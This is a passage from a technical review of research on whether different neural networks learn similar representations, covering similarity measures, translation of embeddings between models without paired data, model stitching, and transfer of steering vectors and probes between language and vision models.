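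*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree joining *n* items has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. In the fruit example, the trees of A and C both link the apple to the pear and the pear to the car, so they match even though the pear's nearest neighbour differs.

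For the same 204 pairs, and after the same calibration, every pair matched better than chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then made the test stricter by giving each shared link a weight that depends on its lengths *d* and *d*′ in the two networks, after putting both on a common scale:

*w* = *e*^(−|log *d* − log *d*′| / *τ*)

Here *τ* sets the tolerance for differences in link length and is not Gröger's threshold. Links whose lengths differ by 10% keep 91% of their value at *τ* = 1, 39% at *τ* = 0.1 and almost nothing at *τ* = 0.01. In the same order, the average scores were 86%, 39% and 6% of the original for neighbours, and 83%, 35% and 6% for trees.

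Some fall is inevitable, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because a stricter test gives the same mismatch a lower score. The percentages are roughly what mismatches of 10 to 20% would produce. Mismatches of that size don't necessarily show good agreement, because distances in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be similar anyway. The better evidence from You and colleagues is that the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, at both the local and the global scale.

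The evidence for global agreement on relations is weaker. Shi and colleagues pointed out that a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of networks they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared, so the score mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than expected by chance in over 90% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with size.

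### One order for the rival measures

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict partly because they set different standards. One standard is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets it also meets the other. Ordering the standards in this way gives what mathematicians call a lattice, in which some standards rank above others and some have no ranking between them. The main ones, in their exact form, are:

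| What must match | Who relied on it |
|---|---|
| All distances | Huh and colleagues, in stating the hypothesis |
| All distances, up to a common scale | Gröger and colleagues, using CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | |
| Each item's *k* nearest neighbours | Huh and colleagues, as evidence |
| The links of the minimum spanning tree | You and colleagues |

Each of the first three standards implies all those below it, but networks can meet either of the last two without meeting the other. Huh and colleagues therefore made a claim about the strongest standard but supported it with evidence for one of the weaker ones.

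Shi and colleagues also found a problem with how Gröger and colleagues corrected CKA. The calibration takes the best score over all layers, but the layer with the highest chance scores tends to set the threshold, and that may not be where the networks agree most. For example, if the best score is 0.40 for a small model and 0.50 for a large one, with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.35, the corrected scores are 0.25 and 0.23. The correction has turned a rise with model size into a slight fall.

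They found this effect in practice. In four families of language models, they measured how closely CKA with vision models followed model size, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correction changed the figure from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ. The figure for Pythia barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families.

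This reopens the question of global convergence without settling it in favour of Huh and colleagues. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. The trend can also depend on a seemingly minor choice in preparing the vectors, even for neighbour overlap, which is robust to a network's width and depth. Huh and colleagues had cut off unusually large values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues analysed BLOOMZ without this cutoff, the trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

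### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because the collection has nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours found by a vision model and those found by a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In one illustration, both models find sensible but different neighbours: the vision model finds a car in the same pose, and the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

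Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They applied the same point to Gröger and colleagues' result. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so the "local" agreement that survived the correction was also quite coarse.

Shi and colleagues replied that the fall comes at least partly from the change of scale, because ten neighbours out of 15 million cover a much smaller region than ten out of 1,024. When *k* grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays nearly constant, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. The two groups therefore largely agree about the measurements, which show that text and image networks group things similarly at a coarse scale and less similarly at finer ones.

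How quickly the agreement weakens as the set of items grows depends on what the networks have in common. Shi and colleagues increased a set of captioned pictures from 256 to 16,384, keeping *k* at 10. With each doubling, the overlap between networks' neighbours fell by about a third for pairs of a vision model and a language model, and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. It fell by less than 1% for copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, that started from different random weights. Chance overlap would have halved each time. The Pythia copies are the closest case here to Yudkowsky's two AIs with the same source code.

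Language models of different designs agree less on details than on overall structure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models by correlating the models' distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences and about 0.10 for only very near neighbours. Some drop is expected, since near neighbours are all at similar distances and a small disturbance can reorder them.

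This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found that agreement was more robust among neighbours. Wu and Khosla explain that they measured how much a given pair of models agrees at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement grows as models become more capable. Agreement among neighbours can therefore grow with capability and still be weaker than overall agreement, which can be strong without growing.

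### Agreement between language models

Language models agree overall on how words relate to each other more than chance would produce. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied 23 models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they found the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used a version of CKA whose chance average is zero to compare how these directions lie relative to each other in different models. The score rose from 0.50 in the first layers to 0.78 in late ones, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The models' ordinary vectors for the same words scored 0.76.

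Models that agree strongly can still differ in what they can do. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba and RWKV, two designs that compress what they have read into a summary of fixed size. All three were trained on the same text. Neighbour overlap between the families grew with model size and reached more than 0.7, compared with 0.01 by chance. But when models with about 2.8 billion parameters (weights) were tested on retrieving facts from early in a long passage, Pythia was right 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never. Across 74 pairs of models, pairs that agreed more did not have more similar scores on the test.

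Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried to separate agreement about a problem from agreement about how to solve it. They gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 language models, using 14 for the main results and two larger ones as a check. For each model, they found the first layer from which a small program could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They treated this layer as the start of the decision stage and compared the models before and after it.

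| Comparison | Questions | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision stage | 800 | 0.875 | not reported |
| After it | 800 | 0.274 | not reported |
| Hard questions (0 to 4 of 14 models correct) | 201 | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Easy questions (10 to 14 correct) | 224 | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Untrained models | 800 | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 800 | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang concluded that models share a way of reading a question but not a way of reasoning about it. They did not correct these CKA scores for chance. Models of this size have vectors of roughly 1,500 to 5,000 numbers, and random vectors of that length would score around 0.9 on 200 questions. The scores for hard and easy questions therefore mean little without other evidence to support each finding.

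The difference between hard and easy questions holds up when measured by neighbour overlap, whose chance level with five neighbours is only about 0.02. Usama and Chang also tested four models without the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. CKA was 0.962 on the 173 questions that none of them solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. Having fewer questions tends to raise CKA's chance level, which should have raised the score on the easy questions. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, but they offer this only as an explanation after the fact.

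The drop at the decision stage is less certain. The questions and models were the same before and after the decision, so the correction would change the comparison only if the vectors spread over far fewer dimensions afterwards. Usama and Chang did not report the number of dimensions or the neighbour overlap. They also reported a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate test, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Murphy and Brostow found that agreement increased towards the late layers, though they tested single words rather than reasoning problems. Showing whether models diverge this sharply would require repeating the test with corrected scores.

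Gröger and colleagues' objection does not overturn the result for untrained models, because neighbour overlap gives the same order and its chance level here is below 0.01. Shuffling would not remove this agreement, because two untrained transformers process the same text in similar ways, so questions with similar wording can get similar vectors in both. Null calibration tests whether networks agree more than unrelated ones would. Measuring how much of that agreement they learned requires a comparison with untrained networks. Agreement between pictures and captions is harder to explain this way, because the two networks receive entirely different inputs.

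Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. A program trained to predict from one model's vectors whether its answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the program relied on changed 1.5% of a model's answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. This is consistent with shared information playing little part in reasoning, but the program's advantage of about three percentage points leaves little shared information to test.

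### Does agreement fall before it rises?

Yudkowsky's claim (d) was that sharing gets harder before it gets easier as AIs become more sophisticated. If he is right, and sharing depends on grouping things alike, agreement should fall over some range of increasing capability. These studies mostly found the opposite. Neighbour overlap between vision and language models rises with capability, and overlap between transformers and the two other designs rises with model size.

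Agreement levels off as models become larger and more capable. Murphy and Brostow found little further growth above about a billion parameters, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision models had stopped rising among recent, stronger language models. Clear declines appeared only when Shi and colleagues changed how they prepared or corrected the scores, so these declines are weak evidence that growing capability makes networks agree less.

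Usama and Chang's results fit (d) somewhat better. If untrained networks agree more than trained ones, agreement must fall at some point during training. But an untrained network has learned nothing that another could use, so losing this early agreement doesn't reduce what networks can trade. Their models also agreed less on the questions they could answer, which might mean that models vary more as they become more competent. But this difference is between questions, not models, and it was about the same size in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters as in the smaller ones.

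The measurements also test only part of the claim. In 2008, Yudkowsky was thinking of programs with very different designs, many of which had no vectors to compare. The smallest language model in these studies has 70 million parameters and may already be past the "hump" he had in mind. The evidence counts against such a hump among today's neural networks, but not against one between the programs of 2008 and these networks. Agreement about neighbours is also not enough for sharing, because a system that receives another's vectors still needs a way to convert them into its own.

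## Can one network's vectors be translated into another's without a dictionary?

Researchers can convert one network's vectors into another's if they have enough anchors, which are inputs given to both networks. Conversion is harder without anchors, because nobody knows which vectors correspond. Since 2025, researchers have converted vectors without anchors for some text networks, in one case using little more than a rotation.

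### Translating with shared examples

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that two AIs could build up a common language by looking at the same apple. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, made a working method out of much the same idea. They choose a set of anchors, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, and replace each item's vector *x* with a list of its similarities to them:

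*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₖ))

Here cos is cosine similarity, the sum from the fruit example computed after scaling both vectors to length 1. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a network's vectors doesn't change it. With the apple and the car as anchors, the pear becomes (0.8, 0.6) in both A and B. In the stretched network C it becomes (0.41, 0.91), so the method depends on the networks having similar angles between items. Moschella and colleagues assumed that the angles would be similar and then tested this.

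One of their tests closely resembles the apple story. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short vector and then rebuilds the picture from it. They trained the same autoencoder five times from different random starts, and joined the compressing half from one run to the rebuilding half from another. The average error over four collections of small pictures rose from 1.58 to 100.56, so the joined halves were useless together. This supports Yudkowsky's claims (a) and (b), that AIs which learn separately hold a concept in different internal forms even when they run the same code. But the remedy can be simple, because when the networks used relative representations from the start, the error rose only from 2.78 to 8.16.

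The method also worked for FastText and Word2Vec, two programs that give every English word a vector but differ in design and training texts. With 300 random words as anchors, the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86 across about 20,000 words. A word's closest match in the other program was usually the same word, though only about half of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both programs.

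However, the receiving network must have been trained to use lists of similarities instead of ordinary vectors. This is rather like the special language for sharing knowledge that Yudkowsky thought AIs would need. The method also loses some accuracy. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier to tell good product reviews from bad ones, using vectors from an English network. It scored 90 out of 100 with that network, and 83, 78 and 66 with Spanish, French and Japanese networks that it had never worked with. With ordinary vectors, the switch lowered the score to between 44 and 54, about what guessing would give. In tests that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, switching image networks lowered the scores from 73–82 to 31–62.

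A later study, *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found that the choice of anchors matters. It examined text encoders, which turn a whole text into a single vector, called an embedding, so that a search program can find related texts. The study compared the distances between texts in encoders from OpenAI and Mistral. In one collection, the two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.8 for texts that were close together and near zero for texts that were far apart. Similarity to a distant anchor is therefore unreliable. The study's method draws many small sets of anchors, finds matching vectors with each set, counts these matches as votes, and uses the most confident matches as new anchors. Starting from 15 known pairs, it found over 90% of the matching texts in one collection.

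### Translating without shared examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used no known pairs. In their scenario, an attacker has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the encoder that produced them. The attacker can run a different encoder on other texts. The researchers' program, vec2vec, therefore has to learn to translate between two sets of vectors that come from entirely different texts.

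The translator consists of several small networks. An input adapter for each encoder carries its vectors into a common space, a shared network processes them there, and an output adapter carries the result into the space of either encoder. Training pushes the translator towards four goals at once:

- Translated vectors should look genuine. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This is the adversarial loss. Discriminators also try to tell which encoder a vector in the common space came from.
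- A vector that goes into the common space and back out to its own encoder should be unchanged. This is reconstruction.
- A vector that goes from the first encoder's space to the second's and back should also be unchanged. This is cycle consistency. If *F* translates one way and *G* the other, the penalty is the average of ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖².
- Translation should preserve the similarities between pairs of items.

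A translator could meet the first three goals and still be wrong. If it turned every apple into a car and every car into an apple, its output would still look like a normal collection of vectors, and translating back would undo the swap. The fourth goal rules this out if pears are more similar to apples than to cars. In an experiment on one pair of encoders, the full translator found the right match 91% of the time. The figure fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed either the fourth goal, cycle consistency, or the discriminators in the common space.

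In their main experiment, Jha and colleagues used five encoders and a collection of search questions with answers from Wikipedia. They trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of one million passages. To test a translator, they translated one encoder's embedding of a new passage and ranked 8,192 real embeddings from the other encoder by how close they were to the translation. When they translated from Granite, an IBM encoder, to GTR, a Google encoder, the right embedding came first 99% of the time and had an average rank of 1.19. Without translation, its average rank was about 4,169, slightly worse than the 4,096 expected by chance.

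Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Between these three, the right embedding came first at least 99% of the time without translation, so six of the twenty directions tested provide little evidence about vec2vec. These encoders probably inherited a common set of coordinates from BERT. For search, they come close to sharing in the strictest sense, in which one network can use another's vectors as they are.

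In the other fourteen directions, vec2vec ranked the right embedding first 82% to 100% of the time. This goes further than Yudkowsky's concession, because the two encoders never need to see the same apple. But they do need to see similar things, since both sets of passages came from one collection.

### Where vec2vec fails

Jha and colleagues also tried the translators on hospital records, which contain many terms that rarely appear in Wikipedia. In nine of the fourteen directions between unrelated encoders, the right embedding ranked first only 1% to 14% of the time. The translations still carried some information, since even in the worst direction the right embedding's average rank was 1,414 out of 8,192. The table shows how often the right embedding ranked first for a few of the directions.

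| Direction | Wikipedia, untranslated | Wikipedia, translated | Hospital records, untranslated | Hospital records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 0% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 1% |
| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 54% |
| E5 to Stella | 100% | 100% | 86% | 46% |

The last two rows help explain the drop. GTE and E5 embed hospital records similarly enough to match 98% of them without the translator, which reduced this to 54%. A translator trained on Wikipedia therefore damaged structure that the two encoders already shared. Unrelated encoders may also differ more on medical text than on Wikipedia, and these results can't separate the two causes. Training a translator on pairs of medical embeddings would help show how much each contributes.

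Translation preserved some medical meaning. Jha and colleagues translated Granite's embeddings of patient records into GTE's space and compared them with 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 36% of patients, compared with 13% without translation and 100% with real GTE embeddings.

Training is also unstable. Jha and colleagues ran it fifteen times for a pair of unrelated encoders, and only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with fourteen of fifteen for a related pair. Their main results come from the best of several runs, but an attacker without pairs of matching vectors could not be sure which run was best.

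Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, therefore reported averages when they repeated the experiment with the same five encoders. They measured the share of candidates that were closer to the translation than the correct match was, which is 50% by chance and 0% for a perfect translation. Vec2vec averaged 41%. They trained on 250,000 passages per encoder instead of a million, which may have contributed to the poor result. But vec2vec had reached 81% accuracy in one of Jha and colleagues' tests with only 50,000 embeddings from one of the two encoders, so unreliable training is the more likely cause.

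### A simpler method

The difficulty turned out to lie mostly in the adversarial training. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, guessed that a linear map close to a rotation would be enough, and looked for one as follows:

1. Subtract each encoder's average vector from its embeddings and scale them to length 1.
2. Sort each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters of similar texts.
3. Match one encoder's clusters to the other's by comparing how similar the clusters are to each other. Goldstone and Rogosky's program matched individual concepts in much the same way.
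4. Repeat this 30 times and use the matched clusters as anchors, so that every text in both sets gets a relative representation.
5. Pair each text with the average of the 50 texts in the other set whose relative representations are most similar, and find the rotation that best fits these pairs.
6. Translate the embeddings with this rotation, pair them again with their new neighbours, and fit a new rotation. Repeat until the result settles.

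With mini-vec2vec, the right embedding ranked first at least 96% of the time in all twenty directions. The method needed 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec usually took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Schnaus and colleagues confirmed the result independently. In their tests of mini-vec2vec, an average of 0.03% of candidates were closer to the translation than the right one was. With their own method, GeoWarP, which does more work to match the clusters, practically none were.

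These scores make the encoders look more alike than they are. After Dar's translation, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 means the vectors are 60 degrees apart. The translation still finds the right target because unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are usually close to 90 degrees apart. A rotation is enough to identify a text among thousands, but it leaves much of the difference between the encoders unexplained.

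The method's accuracy occasionally fell to about 90% between GTR and GTE. Dar reduced the problem by using 30 clusters for that pair, but someone without the right answers might not know to do this. Dar tested the method only on the questions-and-Wikipedia collection, so it isn't clear whether the rotation would hold up better than vec2vec on hospital records.

### Larger models and pictures

The five encoders are small by current standards, with at most 278 million weights. Jha and colleagues also tried a larger encoder, a version of Qwen with 4 billion weights. When they translated from GTE to Qwen, the right embedding ranked first 92% of the time, and in the other direction 88%, though among only 1,024 candidates. Training took 20 days. The results were worse for CLIP, the model trained on both pictures and captions. Accuracy in translating from the text encoders to CLIP ranged from 35%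 for Granite to almost zero for GTE.

Schnaus and colleagues attempted a harder task, matching pictures to captions using vision and text networks that had not been trained on such pairs. They combined seven vision models with three ways of producing text embeddings, using models with up to 8 billion weights. With GeoWarP, 15.4% of candidates were closer than the right one on average, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs. The translation usually found the right kind of scene but not the right picture. It sorted small photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, the average share of closer candidates rose from 15.4% to 23.6%. Larger models were not clearly easier to translate, but Schnaus and colleagues considered their sample too small to settle this.

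They also found that the similarity scores used in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predict whether translation will work. CKA accounted for 73% of the variation in success between pairs of vision and text models, and neighbour overlap for 40%. They used a version of CKA designed to remove chance agreement, and up to 10,000 items, so the networks' width is unlikely to have inflated the CKA scores much. Agreement on overall geometry is therefore useful for predicting translation, even though the evidence that it grows with capability is disputed. Overall geometry may matter more here than neighbour overlap because GeoWarP starts from large clusters and fits one rotation to the whole space.

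A few known pairs make a large difference. With up to 20 pairs, the best rival method had 14 to 28 times as much error as GeoWarP. With more pairs, even a plain rotation can work well across different kinds of data. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), a single rotation with rescaling was used to match X-rays with written reports, and it retrieved the right partner in 77% to 80% of cases. Between two types of satellite image, it did so in 83% to 84% of cases.

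*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) also reports translation without paired examples, using rotations between networks that each learned from a different person's brain scans. But these networks had the same design and training objective, which may account for some of the agreement.

Other attempts failed. Schnaus and colleagues did no better than chance when they tried to match tissue samples to CT or MRI scans, or brain recordings to words. These networks may share nothing, but each test had fewer than 170 matched items, and a tissue sample may contain little information about what a scan shows. A translation can also fail because the method missed a structure the networks share. Researchers cannot yet tell from unpaired vectors alone whether two networks are similar enough to translate.

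### What these translations carry

For text encoders, these results come close to the third sense of sharing, the same geometry up to a linear map. They concern only the single vector an encoder produces for a whole text, and developers train encoders specifically to make these vectors comparable. Contrastive training, the usual method, teaches the network to put two versions of the same item close together and unrelated items far apart. Chen and colleagues found that short distances matched much less closely across encoders trained in other ways.

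A language model that writes text doesn't come with such a vector. In the closest test, Schnaus and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to imagine the scene in a caption and averaged the internal vectors it produced as it wrote its answer. GeoWarP could match these averages to pictures quite well when the captions were short, but none of GeoWarP, mini-vec2vec and vec2vec could do it reliably for a collection of paragraph-length captions.

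An embedding is also only a small part of what a network has learned. Someone who translates it can find related texts or guess a patient's illness, but can't produce an embedding for a new text without running an encoder. The AIs in Yudkowsky's story would have to exchange much more, including whatever each had built on its concept of an apple.

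## Does translated content still work inside the receiving model?

In the tests so far, a translated vector passes if it is closer to the right item than to the others, and no network has to use it. Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about AIs that would use each other's content, so a stricter test places the translation inside a second network and checks whether that network behaves as it would with its own content. This tests for the fifth sense of sharing, the same causal role. A translation can be close to its target and still fail this test, because every later layer computes on it and may magnify a small error.

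### Stitching two networks together

In stitching, researchers join the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a connector, and train only the connector. If the joined network works nearly as well as the originals, B's late layers can apparently use what A's early layers produce. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi ran an early version of this test on image networks in 2015, and Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak returned to it in 2021.

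However, the connector may be recognising the category itself. Suppose A's early layers only passed on the brightness values of a photograph. A large enough connector could learn to recognise apples from those values and write the result in the form B uses. The joined network would then label apples correctly even though A had no such category. Researchers can guard against this by restricting the connector to a linear map or a rotation, training it to reproduce B's internal state instead of to do B's task, or testing it on concepts left out of its training.

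Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the first two safeguards. They took pairs of language models of different sizes from the same family and fitted a map of the form

*h*_B ≈ *h*_A*P* + *b*

where *h*_A and *h*_B are the two models' internal states on the same web text, *P* is a matrix and *b* is a constant vector. They then scored the joined models by their loss. A model's loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better.

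| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When the early layers of GPT-2 small fed into the late layers of GPT-2 medium, the joined model performed almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small. The larger model's late layers could use the smaller model's state, but they couldn't supply what it lacked. The Gemma result is weaker. The joined model's loss of 3.28 was 0.76 above the smaller model's, so it typically gave the right token less than half the probability that the smaller model did. These are also easy cases, because both models in a pair learned from the same data.

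Chen, Merullo and colleagues used the same maps to move a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into a large dictionary of features. Researchers normally train one from scratch for each model. The autoencoder moved from Gemma-2 2B to 9B performed poorly without further training, leaving 42% of the variation in the larger model's states unexplained, compared with 21% in the model it came from. But in the Pythia pair, training that started from a transferred autoencoder needed 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch to explain about 90% of the variation, even counting the computation used to fit the map.

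### Moving a concept as a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's internal state to push its output towards some concept. In the fruit example, a researcher could subtract A's apple from A's car to get (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The map from A to B turns this into (−1, −1). Adding that to B's apple, (0, 1), gives B's car, (−1, 0), so a vector computed entirely from A can change what B represents once it is translated.

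Chen, Merullo and colleagues tried this with languages. They subtracted a model's average state on English sentences from its average state on sentences in another language, such as German, and used the resulting vector to make the model answer English prompts in that language. The table shows the percentage of answers in the intended language, using either the model's own vector or one translated from the other Gemma-2 model.

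| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German transfers almost without loss and Latvian doesn't transfer at all, but transfer worked better for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the map. A map fitted on hardly any Latvian can't be expected to transfer it, so the result doesn't show that the two models share a category for German and not for Latvian. The French result is also hard to interpret because the larger model's own vector barely worked, which makes it a poor standard for judging the translated one.

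Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen, Merullo and colleagues suspect that this too comes from the map. They computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, just after special markers that separate chat turns, and ordinary web text doesn't contain such markers. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) moved concepts between models from different companies. Their "atlas" is a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B in which every feature has a written description, such as "Chess-related terminology and figures". They ran Gemma and a second model on the same 500,000 texts and fitted a rotation between the atlas and the second model's states. A user can then pick a concept from the atlas, translate it and use it to steer the second model.

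To measure how much translation loses, they also computed steering vectors for ten concepts directly in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from texts written to express each concept. They scored the vectors by how much more often the model's output expressed the concept than it did without steering, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own vectors scored 37.8, the translated ones 32.2, and random directions about 2.5. The gap varied widely by layer. The translated vectors did slightly better than Llama's own at layer 3 and scored 14 points lower at layer 19.

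This result also bears on the worry that connectors do some of the work themselves. An ordinary linear regression has more freedom to do so than a rotation, because it can stretch and shear the space as well as turn it. In this test it scored between 2.5 and 6.6, hardly better than chance, so the rotation's success did not come from giving the map more freedom.

### Steering a vision model with words

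The rotation study by Murphy and Brostow goes further, because it moves concepts from models that have only read text into models that handle pictures. Their vectors for words already describe an effect on output, since each is the direction that most promotes its word. For a set of words *w* with vectors *a*_w in one model and *b*_w in another, they looked for the rotation *R* that minimises

Σ ‖*R**a*_w − *b*_w‖²

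and then tested it on words outside the set.

They fitted the rotation *R* on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, in 56 pairings of language models from different families. They checked the side effects of steering as well as the target word. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, but have much less effect on "carburetor". Across some 2,500 other words, the side effects of a translated vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiver's own vector at the middle of the network, and 0.72 near the end. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, while a rotation fitted to shuffled words produced no correlation. Allowing each model's space to stretch along its own axes before and after the rotation closed nearly all of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map. These models therefore differ from each other roughly by a rotation and some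 stretching, as network C differed from A and B.

Murphy and Brostow tested this on pictures using Qwen3-VL, a model from Alibaba that answers questions about images. They subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in a text-only Llama model, rotated the result, and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen then reported an elephant. They also used pictures of two dogs side by side and added a vector of this kind to one half only. Across several such swaps and four source models, Qwen named the new object in that half in 92% of tests. The rate was 100% with Qwen's own vector and 0.05% with no vector added.

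On a plain grey image, the vector still produced the new object's name 26% of the time, so some of its effect is to push the model toward that answer whatever the picture shows. But it also changed Qwen's answers to questions about the object's visual attributes that never mentioned the object's name. With the vector, 74% of those answers matched the new object, up from 6% before.

Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain why words fit its visual representations. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained only on photographs sorted into 1,000 numbered categories, with no text. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model worked in both directions. A language model's vector raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold relative to the rest, but on a logarithmic scale this was only 23% of the effect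 of the classifier's own vector (20% in the other direction). About two-thirds of the rise applied equally to closely related categories, so the translated content was more like "some sort of dog" than a particular breed.

The effect disappeared for image networks trained without category labels. Their ordinary representations agree to some degree with those of language models, but the directions that drive their output do not. This limits what the classifier result can show, because people chose the 1,000 categories and the words came from the same people's language. Training a classifier to produce those categories had already given it part of the human system of categories.

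### Detecting a concept and changing it

The best direction for detecting a concept in a model's internal state may differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and each is 1 higher on average for positive reviews than for negative ones. Among positive reviews, the first number varies widely, with a variance of 4, while the second hardly varies, with a variance of 0.25. The obvious way to change the state from negative to positive is to add (1, 1). But to tell positive reviews from negative ones, it is better to rely almost entirely on the second number, because it is steadier. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the direction (0.25, 4). A direction used to detect a concept this way is called a probe.

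Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how the two kinds of direction survive translation between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The two have to travel differently. A steering vector is a change of state, so the map from A to B carries it across directly. A probe is a rule for scoring states. To apply A's probe to a state of B, one first maps that state back into A, which amounts to using the vector

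*w*_B = *M*ᵀ*w*_A

where *M* is the matrix that maps B's states to A's. For a rotation the two routes give the same answer, but for a general linear map they don't.

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs of models, using maps fitted on neutral text. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the receiver's own probes. Translated steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probes did. By the criteria they had set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive. The scale also makes the probes look better, because losses are harder to see when accuracy is near its maximum. On a scale without this problem, the probes still did better in nine cases.

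They add that the maps fitted neutral text better than the texts about the two concepts, so some of the loss in steering may again come from the map. If the tendency holds up, much of the evidence about shared categories is a little too favourable to sharing, because it is easier to find the same information in two models than to use one model to control the other.

### How one model can read another's cache

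A steering vector carries a single concept. A KV cache is the internal state that a language model stores of the text it has read, and exchanging these caches is the closest thing to the trade in thoughts that Yudkowsky doubted.

A transformer writes one token at a time. For every token it has already read, each layer stores two vectors: a key *k*, which determines when the token is relevant, and a value *v*, which holds what to retrieve. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query *q* and compares it with every key. Token *n* gets the weight

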